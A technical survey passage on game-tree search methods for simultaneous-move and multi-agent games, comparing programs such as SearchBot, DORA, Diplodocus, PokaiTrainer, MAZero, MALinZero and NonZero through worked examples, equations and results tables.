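In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the network leaves scissors off both players' shortlists.

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 |

If both players' shortlists in rock-paper-scissors leave out scissors, paper is better than rock against either remaining move, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose paper every time. An opponent who plays scissors then wins every round. Running more simulations does not help, since none of them includes scissors. The game's value does not reveal the problem either, because it is 0 with or without scissors.

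The damage depends on whose list has the gap.

| Scissors missing from | Program's strategy | Value found by the search | Actual payoff against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither list | a third each | 0 | 0 |
| the program's own list | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| the opponent's list | paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| both lists | always paper | 0 | −1 |

If the program's own list omits a move, the program loses that option, and the value it computes already reflects the loss. Omitting one of the opponent's moves is worse, because the program then plays for a payoff that the opponent can prevent by playing the omitted move. In a deeper tree, the resulting overestimate also passes up to earlier positions.

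Something similar happened in PokaiTrainer, Yu's program for doubles Pokémon. In the earliest versions that played people online, the shortlist of opposing actions favoured attacks. It omitted Protect, a move that blocks attacks on its user for one turn, on 48 per cent of the turns when it was legal. Yu fixed this by ranking the opponent's actions using the policy network's probabilities, weighted by how likely each possible opposing team was. With the same network, the win rate in a 512-game test rose from 41.8 to 57.8 per cent.

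Training can make an omission from the shortlist permanent, because the network learns from the strategies that the search returns and never raises the probability of an action that is never shortlisted. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* describes a position in which France looks strong, but Austria has exactly two actions that would dislodge a French unit. A random draw from Austria's legal actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking either of them.

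### Filling the gaps

One fix is to reserve places on the shortlist for kinds of action that the network tends to underrate. PokaiTrainer shortlists 16 actions for the opponent. It reserves a third of the places for actions in which a Pokémon switches out and a third of the remaining places for actions that use the once-per-battle transformation, which leaves about seven for the other actions that the network rates highest.

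A second fix is the double-oracle method from the section on fixed-depth search, which adds to each player's shortlist that player's best reply to the current solution. In the example, the best reply to paper is scissors, so scissors joins both lists and the next solution is correct. The method requires comparing all the actions to find the best reply, which is impossible in Diplomacy.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* therefore looks for good replies by changing actions that already work. Its program, DORA, takes one of the more probable actions in the current solution, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units around it. It generates 1,000 variants during training and 10,000 during play, and adds the best one to the list if it improves the player's result by more than a small margin. Testing 10,000 variants against the opponent's 20 most probable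 actions takes 200,000 position estimates, compared with 2,500 for solving a matrix of 50 by 50 actions.

The third repair is to add actions at random, and in Diplomacy it hardly works. DORA's designers trained three versions for a two-player form of the game and rated them on the Elo scale:

| Additions during training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 927 |
| Best of a random sample of legal actions | 956 |
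| Best of the local variants | 1,023 |

Each rating has a standard error of 13 points. The 96-point gap between the first and last versions corresponds to winning about 63 per cent of games. Most random combinations of orders are useless, but changing a few neighbouring orders in a good action often leaves it good.

### One turn of search in Diplomacy

Researchers worked mainly on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk to each other. In 2020, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* handled the huge number of actions by sampling some from a policy and choosing the one that did best against sampled play by the other powers. Later that year, Gray, Lerer and colleagues presented SearchBot in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot looks for an equilibrium among the shortlisted actions instead of a best reply.

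SearchBot chooses its orders in four steps.

1. A policy network trained on 46,148 games between people proposes the most probable actions for each power, usually five per unit. A power with three units gets 15 actions and one with 17 units gets 85.
2. All seven powers run regret matching on these lists for between 256 and 4,096 rounds.
3. To value a joint action, the program lets the policy network move for everyone for two or three more movement phases and then takes a value estimate.
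4. The program draws its action from the strategy of the final round.

Even with shortlists of 50 actions each, the seven powers have about 8 × 10¹¹ joint actions, too many for a full matrix. So in each round, the program draws one action per power and calculates what each power's alternatives would have earned against the other powers' drawn actions, which takes 350 evaluations. A turn took between 2 and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The search covers only the current turn, and Gray and colleagues note that its size would grow exponentially with depth.

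SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website. An average player scores 14.3 per cent, a seventh of the total. SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

The search accounts for much of this strength. Against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program that imitated human play, SearchBot scored 20.2 per cent with its policy network alone and 51.1 per cent with search. Even a search over two actions beat the network alone by a wide margin.

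Gray and colleagues also built a program that plays the best reply to the policy network's moves. It scored 69.3 per cent against six copies of that network, compared with 52.7 per cent for SearchBot. But it scored only 11.1 per cent against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2 per cent against six copies of the best-reply program. SearchBot, which seeks an equilibrium, did worse against predictable opponents but was the better choice against opponents that also searched.

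Two leading human players then tried to find weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of a program. They scored 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 per cent against SearchBot's policy network and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot, over 35 games each. A trained opponent did better, scoring at least 42 per cent against six copies of a fast imitation of SearchBot, although the imitation is weaker than SearchBot.

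### Learning the shortlist from scratch

SearchBot learned its shortlists from human games, whereas DORA (2021) learns them without human games, by playing against itself. At each turn, DORA samples 250 actions per player from its network and keeps the 50 most probable. It solves the restricted game with regret matching and adds best replies to the lists as described above. The network then learns to propose the actions in the solution and to predict the solution's value.

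In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA won 87 per cent of 26 games against top human players. Correcting for luck in the moves it drew from its mixed strategies reduced its score to 78 per cent, still far ahead of the humans. Training took about a week on 192 graphics processors.

A program can beat the best human players and still have a bad shortlist. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* trained opponents to beat DORA. An opponent that improved only its value estimates and kept DORA's proposal network won 65.7 per cent of games, while one that also learned new proposals won 90.5 per cent. Much of DORA's weakness therefore lay in actions that its own network rarely proposed. Adding best replies to DORA's shortlist during play reduced the second opponent's win rate only to 85.8 per cent.

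With seven players, DORA also ran into the problem of several equilibria. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11 per cent, below the average of 14.3 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORAs from two separate training runs did badly against each other, scoring 3.2 and 7.5 per cent. Each run had learned its own conventions, such as which unit attacks and which supports.

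### Anchoring the search to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built on a method named piKL, which penalises a strategy for departing from human play. After many rounds of search, a player chooses action *a* with probability

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\; h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $h(a)$ is the probability that a network trained on human games gives the action, $Q(a)$ is the action's average payoff in the search and λ is the strength of the anchor. If people chose evenly among all the actions, this would be the smooth best response of a logit equilibrium with rationality parameter 1/λ.

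Suppose one action is worth 0.30 and people choose it 10 per cent of the time, while another is worth 0.25 and people choose it 90 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.1, the player chooses the better action 15 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. At λ = 0.01, the player chooses it 94 per cent of the time.

Using a single λ means modeling every player as equally attached to convention. Bakhtin and colleagues instead draw each player's λ at random in every round from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Their program, Diplodocus, chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it comes close to a best reply to a population of players who follow convention to different degrees. On the first turn it uses larger values to vary its openings. It searches one turn ahead over up to 30 actions per player.

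Four programs played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The ranks are among the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games.

| Program | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with strong anchors | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, trained with a wider range of anchors | 26% | 3 |
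| Best reply to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not show which of the first three programs is strongest, but DORA clearly scored lower. All the programs choose from shortlists, and the same study found that programs trained without an anchor became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. A shortlist drawn from such a network is likely to miss moves that human opponents will make.

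Diplomacy research then moved on to negotiation. Cicero, a later program that combined search with language models, reached human-level play in the full game, according to *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021).

### Growing a tree over hidden information

Diplomacy has no chance events, and players hide only their current orders. *Student of Games* describes a search method for games in which information stays hidden longer. Each node represents what both players can see, together with the probability of each possible hidden situation. In poker, a node represents the bets and shared cards, plus a probability for every hand each player might hold.

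The method, growing-tree counterfactual regret minimisation, alternates between two phases. The first updates the regrets at every node of the current tree, using a network to estimate the values at the tree's edge. The second runs simulations to decide where to add new nodes, so the tree grows more along important lines of play. Schmid and colleagues prove that, if the tree grows in a suitable way, the strategy's exploitability after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to an error set by the value network.

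One program built on this method played four games. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive, it won 55 per cent of its games using 400 simulations per move, while its opponent, the previous best program, used 10 million. In poker it beat the strongest openly available program by a small but reliable margin, using a kind of shortlist that cut about 20,000 possible bets to four or five. At Go it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero used half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suggest that MCTS is more efficient than regret updates when nothing is hidden. Each update also covers the whole tree, so the running time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

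In all four games, only one player moves at a time.

### PokaiTrainer: matrices, hidden teams and a budget

Yu adapted the method to doubles Pokémon, where both players choose at once from about 100 actions each. At the root, PokaiTrainer considers all of its own actions and 16 of the opponent's. Deeper in the tree, it considers 16 for each player.

Each player arrives with six Pokémon, shown to both sides, and secretly picks four to use. That makes 15 possible opposing teams at the start and at most six once the first two Pokémon appear. Every node below that point can therefore need six matrices of 16 by 16 cells, or 1,536 cells in all. PokaiTrainer solves them together for

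$$V=\max_{\sigma}\;\sum_{w} b(w)\,\min_{a_2}\,U_w(\sigma,a_2)$$

where $b(w)$ is the probability that the opponent brought team *w*, and $U_w(\sigma,a_2)$ is the expected payoff of the program's mixed strategy σ when an opponent with that team plays $a_2$. The program has to use the same σ against every team, while the opponent knows which team is real and can reply accordingly.

Solving each matrix separately can give the wrong move. Suppose move A scores 0 against the first possible team and 1 against the second, move B scores 1 and 0, and move C scores 0.7 against both. The teams have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Separate searches recommend B for the first team and A for the second. But the program doesn't know which team it faces, so its best move is C, which averages 0.7, compared with 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. Foul Play, the one-against-one Pokémon program, runs a separate search for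 each opposing team that it samples, and Schmid and colleagues warn that methods of this type are not guaranteed to approach an optimal strategy, however long they run.

PokaiTrainer assumes that the opponent knows PokaiTrainer's hidden choices. This simplifies the calculation and makes the strategy cautious, but it prevents the program from exploiting the opponent's ignorance. The opponent's exact statistics, such as speed, are also hidden. After each turn, the program replays the turn under several candidate statistics and gives more weight to those that make the observed damage and move order likely.

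Each simulation starts at the root and draws a possible opposing team, an action for each player and a chance outcome. It repeats these draws until it reaches a position outside the tree, then adds that position. Half of the time, it picks a player's action by the PUCT rule. Otherwise it draws the action from the player's current average strategy, so the tree also grows along the actions the equilibrium mixes between. Student of Games counts the nodes it adds, whereas PokaiTrainer charges each node against a budget and stops growing the tree when the budget runs out. A new turn uses a hundred times as much of the budget as a mid-turn replacement, and both use more when more opposing teams remain possible.

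PokaiTrainer won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three sets, played in two runs of 75 on a public ranking site against people with an average rating of about 1320. Its rating peaked at 1492, briefly putting it in the top 500, but kept falling back to between 1350 and 1400. People did not visibly learn to exploit it within a set. Over three runs, it won 53 per cent of first games, 51 per cent of second games and 62 per cent of third games.

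On turns where Yu could check, the shortlist contained the opponent's actual pair of moves only 64 per cent of the time. It contained each Pokémon's individual move 97 per cent of the time, so most of the misses were pairs whose two moves were both on the list, but not together. Even so, doubling the opponent's list at the root to 32 pairs did not seem to help. The version with the longer list won 47.3 per cent of games against the original.

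An earlier section described an informed opponent that failed to exploit PokaiTrainer's equilibrium strategy. That opponent chose its replies from the program's own matrices. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an opponent with the same restriction could play only rock or paper, so it would never beat a program that always played paper. The result therefore supports the way PokaiTrainer solves its matrices but provides little evidence about its shortlists. DORA's trained opponents were a harder test because they could learn new proposals, and they exposed a much larger weakness.

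### Search against the bare network

Yu also tested PokaiTrainer's policy networks without search, and they lost 71 per cent of their games to a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material. Yu then trained a policy specifically to play without search, first by imitation and then through 256,000 games against itself. This policy won 39.5 per cent of its games against the simple program.

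Adding search reversed the order. With PokaiTrainer's search, a network trained only to imitate people, without self-play, beat that policy in 70.3 per cent of games. But the same combination was only about even with the simple program, which the fully trained program beat easily, so search could not replace full training.

The search depends on the value network, which overrates early positions. Yu compared an early network's estimates with the results of about 36,000 positions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimates were too high by an average of 0.28 on the first two turns and 0.01 after turn seven. For the games against people, Yu used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of winning and the result. Always guessing 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. The values after search scored 0.22 on the first three turns and 0.10 from turn eight.

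Search removes only part of the network's error. Over all turns, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.214 for the network and 0.171 after search. Early in the game, every line of play in the tree ends in an estimate, but near the end many lines finish within the tree, so real results replace estimates. In 33 late positions with known value ranges, the search's values fell inside the range even with the least accurate network, although 79 per cent of that network's direct estimates fell outside it.

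Yu also built pairs of positions that differ in one fact, such as which Pokémon is faster, where one is a proven win and the other a proven loss. The correct gap in value is 2, but in the later part of training the networks gave gaps of about 0.2. Retraining the value output only on real game results did not make the program stronger, and it still rated the proven losses as slightly favourable. Yu concludes that self-play rarely reaches positions from which the networks could learn these distinctions.

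### Proposals from small solved games

A shortlist can come from small solved games instead of a neural network. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* uses this approach in games where teams of pursuers try to catch evaders before they reach an exit. The solved games, with one or two pursuers against one evader, also supply the program's value estimates. At each new node, the program takes the pursuers nearest to each evader and samples moves from the equilibria of the small games between them. It then adds moves along shortest paths and some random team moves. With at most 2,000 simulations and four turns of depth, a decision takes about half a second.

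The table gives the pursuers' scores against the evader route that is worst for them, on maps of 200 and 151 points. A score of 1 means the pursuers always succeed.

| Pursuers | Scotland Yard map | Atlanta map |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search with regret matching | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Guided search with decoupled UCT | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Small-game strategies without search | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| MT-PSRO, a trained policy | 0.05 | 0.49 |
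| NSGZero, neural networks with tree search | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When hand-written proposals replaced the small games, the score on the Scotland Yard map fell to 0.58 with regret matching and to 0.30 with decoupled UCT. Leaving out the games with two pursuers lowered the scores even more, to 0.15 and 0.12, because those games supply both the coordinated proposals and the estimates of the value of coordination.

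The comparison favours the new program in one respect, because its two learned rivals had trained against evaders who take the shortest path. Against such evaders on the Scotland Yard map, the rivals scored 0.97 and 0.98, while guided search scored 0.82 and 0.96. The worst-case test uses evader routes fixed in advance, so an evader who reacts might do more damage. Against an evader that used the same guided search, over 20 turns on that map, the small-game strategies alone scored 0.80 and guided search scored 0.87 or 0.95. Solving the game of two pursuers and one evader beforehand took six and a half hours for the larger map.

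### The case for playing without search

Some of the strongest game programs do no search when they play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepNash, which reached human expert level at Stratego, a board game in which players secretly arrange their pieces and then take turns. DeepNash learned its policy entirely from self-play, using a learning rule designed to approach an equilibrium. The DeepNash team judged that the search methods used for Go, chess and poker would need too much computation for a game as complex as Stratego. Student of Games has this difficulty because it must list every hidden situation consistent with what the players have seen.

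Schmid and colleagues reply that a program without search has to store everything in its network, which usually takes more training and a larger network. Ataraxos, a Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), gives some support to this view. It combines self-play with search during play, and it beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin, the first superhuman result in the game. It also used orders of magnitude less computing and data than earlier efforts, but its training method was new too, so the reduction can't be attributed to search alone.

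Training a good policy need not take much computation, though. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy network for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and a very large number of actions. Training used a standard learning method, rewarded only wins and losses, and took seven days on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ranking, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. PokaiTrainer's self-play took less than half as much processor time, about 250 hours on a graphics processor, but it ran on different hardware and reached a lower level of play.

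The clearest evidence for search comes from tests that run the same network with and without it. SearchBot and PokaiTrainer both did much better with search, but their policy networks were fairly weak alone, which left room for improvement. Search also needs an accurate simulator of the game and enough time to use it. Gray and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier breakthroughs used search, with real-time strategy games the major exception.

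Extra search can also stop helping before the time runs out. Yu ran two versions of PokaiTrainer on the ranking site, a fast one with a median of 2.7 seconds per decision and a slower one with a median of 23 seconds. In testing, the slower version won 59.6 per cent of its games against the fast one, but against people it won 45 of 75 sets and the fast version won 44.

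## Planning for teams that share one goal

In Diplomacy and doubles Pokémon, opponents choose at the same time, and there are far too many joint actions to list. A team whose members all receive the same payoff faces only the second difficulty. Examples are a fleet of delivery drones, or the units one player commands against a scripted computer opponent. If one planner chooses for the whole team, some joint action is at least as good as any random mixture, and there is no opponent to guess it. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* that this is an ordinary one-player planning problem whose actions are the joint actions.

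In a team, the planner can choose the agents' actions one at a time, in any order, without changing the best payoff. UCT and PUCT therefore need no change in principle. This differs from matching pennies, where the order of choice changes the value of the game.

The number of joint actions is still a problem, because eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million, and the programs in this section run only 50 or 100 simulations per search. If the payoffs follow no pattern, no method can reliably find a single good joint action without trying most of them. Every practical method therefore assumes something about the payoffs. In *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023) prove that their planning algorithms avoid exponential computation if a linear model can describe the values and a fast procedure can find the best joint action for any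 function in that model. Their bounds improve further when the model is a sum of separate terms for the agents.

### Sampling joint actions from a policy

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of the game's rules and searches inside that model, but it still lists every action at each node. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, removed the list. When their program, Sampled MuZero, adds a node, it draws *K* actions from a proposal distribution β, usually the network's own policy, and searches only those. It then picks the action with the highest

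$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where $\hat\beta(a)$ is the share of the *K* draws that produced action *a*. The rest is the PUCT rule.

The extra fraction stops the policy from counting twice. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.02 and the program draws ten actions. The action appears in about 18 per cent of searches. If the search also gave it a weight of 0.02, its average weight over many searches would be about 0.004. With the correction, its weight is 0.1 when the program draws it once, and its average weight is 0.02, which matches the policy's probability.

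Hubert and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches that of a full search as *K* grows, with a random error whose variance shrinks as 1/*K*. In Go, which has 362 actions, a program that sampled 50 played nearly as well as one that searched them all. In the video game Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, three samples were nearly enough to match a full search, but two were too few. Each test used a single training run.

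Joint actions are harder to sample, because a good one requires every agent to draw a good action at once. Suppose each agent's policy gives the right action a probability of 0.9, and the program draws ten joint actions. With eight agents, at least one draw is entirely right 99.6 per cent of the time. With 27 agents, this happens 45 per cent of the time. If the policies give the right action a probability of only 0.5, it happens just 4 per cent of the time with eight agents.

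*Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAZero, which applies this approach to teams. MAZero samples ten joint actions per node, runs 100 simulations, and makes two changes to get more out of few samples.

- It scores actions optimistically. An ordinary average includes every bad continuation that the search tried. MAZero's learned model always returns the same outcome for the same joint action, and the team can choose the best continuation later. So MAZero averages only the top quarter of the values at each depth below a node, and gives less weight to deeper ones because the model's errors grow with depth.
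- It learns more from good samples than from bad ones. If all ten sampled actions are poor, a network that imitates the search still learns to copy the least bad of them. MAZero multiplies each action's training weight by $e^{A/3}$, where *A* is the action's estimated advantage over the value of the position. An advantage of 3 multiplies the weight by 2.7 and a disadvantage of 3 by 0.37.

Liu and colleagues also tested the two changes on a one-player landing task with 400 actions. After 250,000 steps of experience, the average score was 185 with the changes and 104 without. After a million steps, the scores were 277 and 274, so the changes sped up learning but barely changed the final score.

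The main tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The learning program controls one side's units and the game's built-in program controls the other. On all eight maps that Liu and colleagues report, MAZero won more often than five learning methods that don't use a model and one that does, given the same amount of experience. Its lead was most notable on a map where two units face 64 enemies. Each of the two units has up to 70 actions, so the team has at most 4,900 joint actions. Liu and colleagues mention a map with 10⁴² joint actions as a typical team problem, but it is not among the eight.

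Most of the benefit of the search came during training. When the units played without search, each using its own policy and its own view of the battle, they kept about 90 per cent of their win rate on average. The exception was a map with two units against one enemy, where the win rate fell from 95 to 62 per cent.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Sampled MuZero as the extension of MuZero for very large action spaces. The newer team methods keep its sampling step but use a model of the payoff to consider joint actions outside the sample.

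### Splitting the payoff over small groups

In many teams, an agent's choice matters directly only to a few others. Two drones that approach the same landing site affect each other, while drones on opposite sides of a city do not. A coordination graph records this by drawing a line between each pair of agents whose choices interact. Choudhury and colleagues then assume that the payoff is a sum of terms for single agents and linked pairs:

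$$Q(a)=\sum_i Q_i(a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

If eight agents with ten actions each form a line and interact only with their neighbours, there are 80 single-agent terms and 700 pair terms. Each simulation updates all seven pair tables. Each table has 100 cells, so the number of simulations needed to fill them depends on the number of joint actions per pair rather than the size of the team.

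The planner must still find the best of the 100 million joint actions, and it can do so exactly by variable elimination. It first finds agent 1's best action for each of agent 2's ten actions. This step takes 100 sums in total and leaves ten numbers. The planner adds these to the next pair table, repeats the step for agent 2, and continues down the line. The whole search takes about 700 sums. The method works badly on dense graphs. If all eight agents interact with one another, agent 1's best action depends on the other seven, and the first step alone goes through all 100 million combinations.

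Choudhury and colleagues replace variable elimination with Max-Plus, in which neighbouring agents exchange messages. For each action of agent *j*, agent *i* sends the best total that it and its other neighbours could achieve if *j* took that action. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. The planner can stop after any round, whereas variable elimination gives no answer until it finishes. Max-Plus finds the optimum if the graph has no loops, but this is generally not guaranteed if it does.

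The exploration bonus is harder to split among pairs of agents than the payoff. The usual bonus depends on how often the search has tried the whole joint action, so it can't be written as a sum over pairs. Choudhury and colleagues instead give each pair and each agent its own bonus, which they describe as a heuristic. They add the pair bonus only after the last round of message passing, because it would otherwise accumulate with every pass around a loop in the graph.

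In 2021 tests, the method matched or beat search with variable elimination on a standard network-maintenance problem and ran much faster. On a drone-delivery problem where the graph changes as the drones move, it handled teams too large for the other tree searches. The method requires a graph that correctly shows which agents affect which others. The simulator used in the tests also returns a separate reward for each agent, which makes it easier to credit the right pair of agents than a single team score would.

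### One number per agent and action

*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) learns one number for each action of each agent and estimates a joint payoff by adding the numbers for the chosen actions, with no pair terms. For eight agents with ten actions each, the search learns 80 numbers instead of 100 million. If the payoff is exactly such a sum and the search observes it without noise, 73 trials determine every joint payoff. The planner tries one joint action, then runs 8 × 9 = 72 more trials, each of which changes one agent's action in that joint action.

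MALinZero estimates the numbers at each node from the results of its simulations. It writes a joint action *a* as a list of 80 zeros and ones, with a one for each agent's chosen action, and picks the joint action with the highest

$$a^{\top}\theta + c\,P(a)\,\mathrm{trace}(V)\,\sqrt{a^{\top}V^{-1}a}$$

Here θ holds the 80 estimates, so $a^{\top}\theta$ is the predicted payoff. *V* is an 80 by 80 table that records how often the search has tried each pair of individual actions together. The square root is large when the search has little data on the actions in *a*, and it shrinks as the search tries those actions in any combination. A joint action can therefore lose most of its bonus before the search tries it. The trace of *V*, the sum of its diagonal, grows in proportion to the number of visits.

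A node starts with a few joint actions sampled from the policy, as in Sampled MuZero. The rule then adds others from the full set of joint actions until the node reaches its limit, and after that the search chooses only among the actions in the node. MALinZero also penalises underestimates more than overestimates when it fits θ, because an underestimate could cause the search to miss the best joint action.

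Tang and colleagues prove that, if the payoff is a sum of this kind plus random noise, the total regret after *T* rounds is at most of the order of

$$nd\,\sqrt{\mu T}\,\ln T$$

for *n* agents with *d* actions each, where μ reflects how unevenly the fit treats errors. The bound depends on *nd* = 80 and not on $d^n$. It is still far too loose for a short search. With μ = 1 and constants ignored, bringing the average regret down to 1 takes about 1.3 million rounds, and the programs run 100.

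The proof also covers a different rule from the one above. It replaces $c\,P(a)\,\mathrm{trace}(V)$ with a slowly growing number, so the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. With the trace, the bonus does not shrink. For a single agent, an action that receives half of all visits has a bonus factor of about 4.5 after 10 visits and 14 after 100, compared with 0.53 and 0.20 under PUCT. These figures are inconsistent with Tang and colleagues' statement that their rule reduces to PUCT for a single agent.

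Finding the joint action with the highest score is also difficult. The predicted payoff alone is easy to maximise, because each agent can take its own best action, but the bonus makes each agent's best choice depend on the others' choices, as it does on coordination graphs. Tang and colleagues point to an algorithm that reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score.

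### When neither agent gains alone

Additive models fail when agents have to change together. Suppose two agents can each stay (0) or switch (1), and the team receives 1 only if both switch:

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays** | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 switches** | 0 | 1 |

When both agents stay, neither gains by switching alone. A planner that changes one agent's action at a time gets three payoffs of 0, and an additive model fitted to them predicts 0 for the fourth cell, where both switch.

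The mixed difference, which is zero for every additive payoff, detects the problem:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=1-0-0+0=1$$

When both players switch, the team's gain is the sum of the gains from each switching alone plus the mixed difference, here 0 + 0 + 1. The mixed difference can be positive even when switching makes the team worse off. If the team scores 1 when both stay, 0 when only one switches and 0.5 when both switch, the mixed difference is 1.5, but the team loses 0.5 when both switch.

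An additive model can sometimes escape the trap through random exploration. If each agent independently switches in one simulation out of ten, switching earns 0.1 on average and staying earns 0, so the model eventually favours switching. But if the team receives −0.2 when only one agent switches, switching averages −0.08 and staying −0.02, so the model settles on staying however many simulations it runs.

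Richer models represent more kinds of coordination but have more to learn. For eight agents with ten actions each:

| Model of the payoff | Numbers to learn | Smallest pattern that it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| One term per agent and action | 80 | Two agents who must switch together |
| Single terms and pairs along a line | 780 | Two unlinked agents who must switch together |
| Single terms and all pairs | 2,880 | Three agents who must switch together |
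| One entry per joint action | 100 million | None |

### Changing one or two agents at a time

*NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this trap. It keeps a small set of candidate joint actions at each node and proposes new ones by changing the actions of one or two agents. With eight agents and ten actions each, any joint action has 72 possible one-agent changes and 2,268 two-agent changes. NonZero ranks single changes by their predicted gain and uses the mixed difference to find pairs of changes that work well together.

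The predictions come from a learned reward network and a smaller model fitted at each node. The search samples a random pair of changes, uses the reward network to predict the payoffs with neither change, with each one alone and with both, and computes the mixed difference. It then adjusts the smaller model to match these payoffs and differences. This all happens inside the learned model, so it requires no extra play in the real game.

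Sampling pairs at random limits what one search can find. If exactly one of the 2,268 double changes helps, a random sample of 100 includes it about 4 per cent of the time. NonZero therefore depends on what its networks have learned from earlier positions.

The smaller model has a further limit if its inputs describe only each agent's own action. It adds up one term per agent and passes the total through asinh, an increasing function, so if neither agent's switch raises the total alone, both switches together cannot raise it either. The model therefore cannot represent the example above, even when the reward network predicts it correctly. Tang and colleagues describe the model as a combination of per-agent rewards, which suggests that this limit applies.

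NonZero looks for a local optimum, which is a joint action that no change by one or two agents improves by more than a small margin. Its payoff can be far below the best possible. For example, if the team receives 1 only when three agents switch together, staying is a local optimum with a payoff of 0. Including changes by three agents would rule out this local optimum, but it adds 40,824 possibilities at every step.

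Tang and colleagues bound the regret relative to a local optimum at order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The bound on average regret therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. They assume that payoffs and interactions change smoothly from one joint action to the next. Their proof also has the search move through a continuous space of action descriptions, where a step need not land on a legal joint action. They claim an exponential advantage over UCB, but they compare the difficulty of finding a local optimum in a structured payoff with that of finding the best action in an arbitrary one.

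### Results on matrix games and StarCraft

MALinZero and NonZero used the same three sets of tests. In the matrix games, every agent picks an action and the team receives a shared payoff, with no later positions to plan for. Each search sampled three joint actions per node and ran 50 simulations. The table shows scores for eight agents with ten actions each, after 2,000 training steps. MAPPO and QMIX are learning methods that do not search.

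| Program | Additive payoff | Additive payoff plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| NonZero | 712 | 697 |
| MALinZero | 705 | 693 |
| MAZero | 693 | 672 |
| MAPPO | 682 | 657 |
| QMIX | 679 | 648 |
| MAZero without a policy in its bonus | 672 | 587 |
| AlphaZero adapted to teams | 654 | 633 |

The margins are small. In the eight-agent games, MALinZero scored 2 to 3 per cent more than MAZero, its closest rival, and NonZero scored 3 to 4 per cent more. Each score has a spread of 12 to 19 points, which is as large as many of the gaps. The NonZero study reports an improvement of up to 14 per cent, which matches its lead over QMIX, not MAZero. It does not compare NonZero with MALinZero, but the two studies report identical scores for the other programs, so the table can compare them. The two new programs differ by about 1 per cent or less.

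These matrix games don't test whether a program can coordinate agents. In the additive version, the payoff is the sum of the agents' action numbers, so each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do. The version both studies call "non-linear" is the same sum with random noise added. Neither version contains a deliberate trap like the double switch. When Tang and colleagues removed the mixed differences from NonZero, its scores in these games fell more than when they removed the network that sets the smaller model's starting values. Since the games don't reward coordination, the mixed differences must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the smaller model fit better.

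The StarCraft battles are a better test, because units do more damage when they attack the same target. With seven sampled joint actions and 100 simulations, MALinZero won over 95 per cent of battles on three SMAC maps. It reached MAZero's win rate with 50 to 70 per cent less experience. SMACv2, a harder version, varies the unit types and starting positions between battles. On three SMACv2 maps with five units a side, MALinZero won about twice as often as the other methods tested. NonZero had almost the same results, winning over 96 per cent of battles on the SMAC maps with the same saving in experience, and nearly doubling the win rate on some of the SMACv2 maps.

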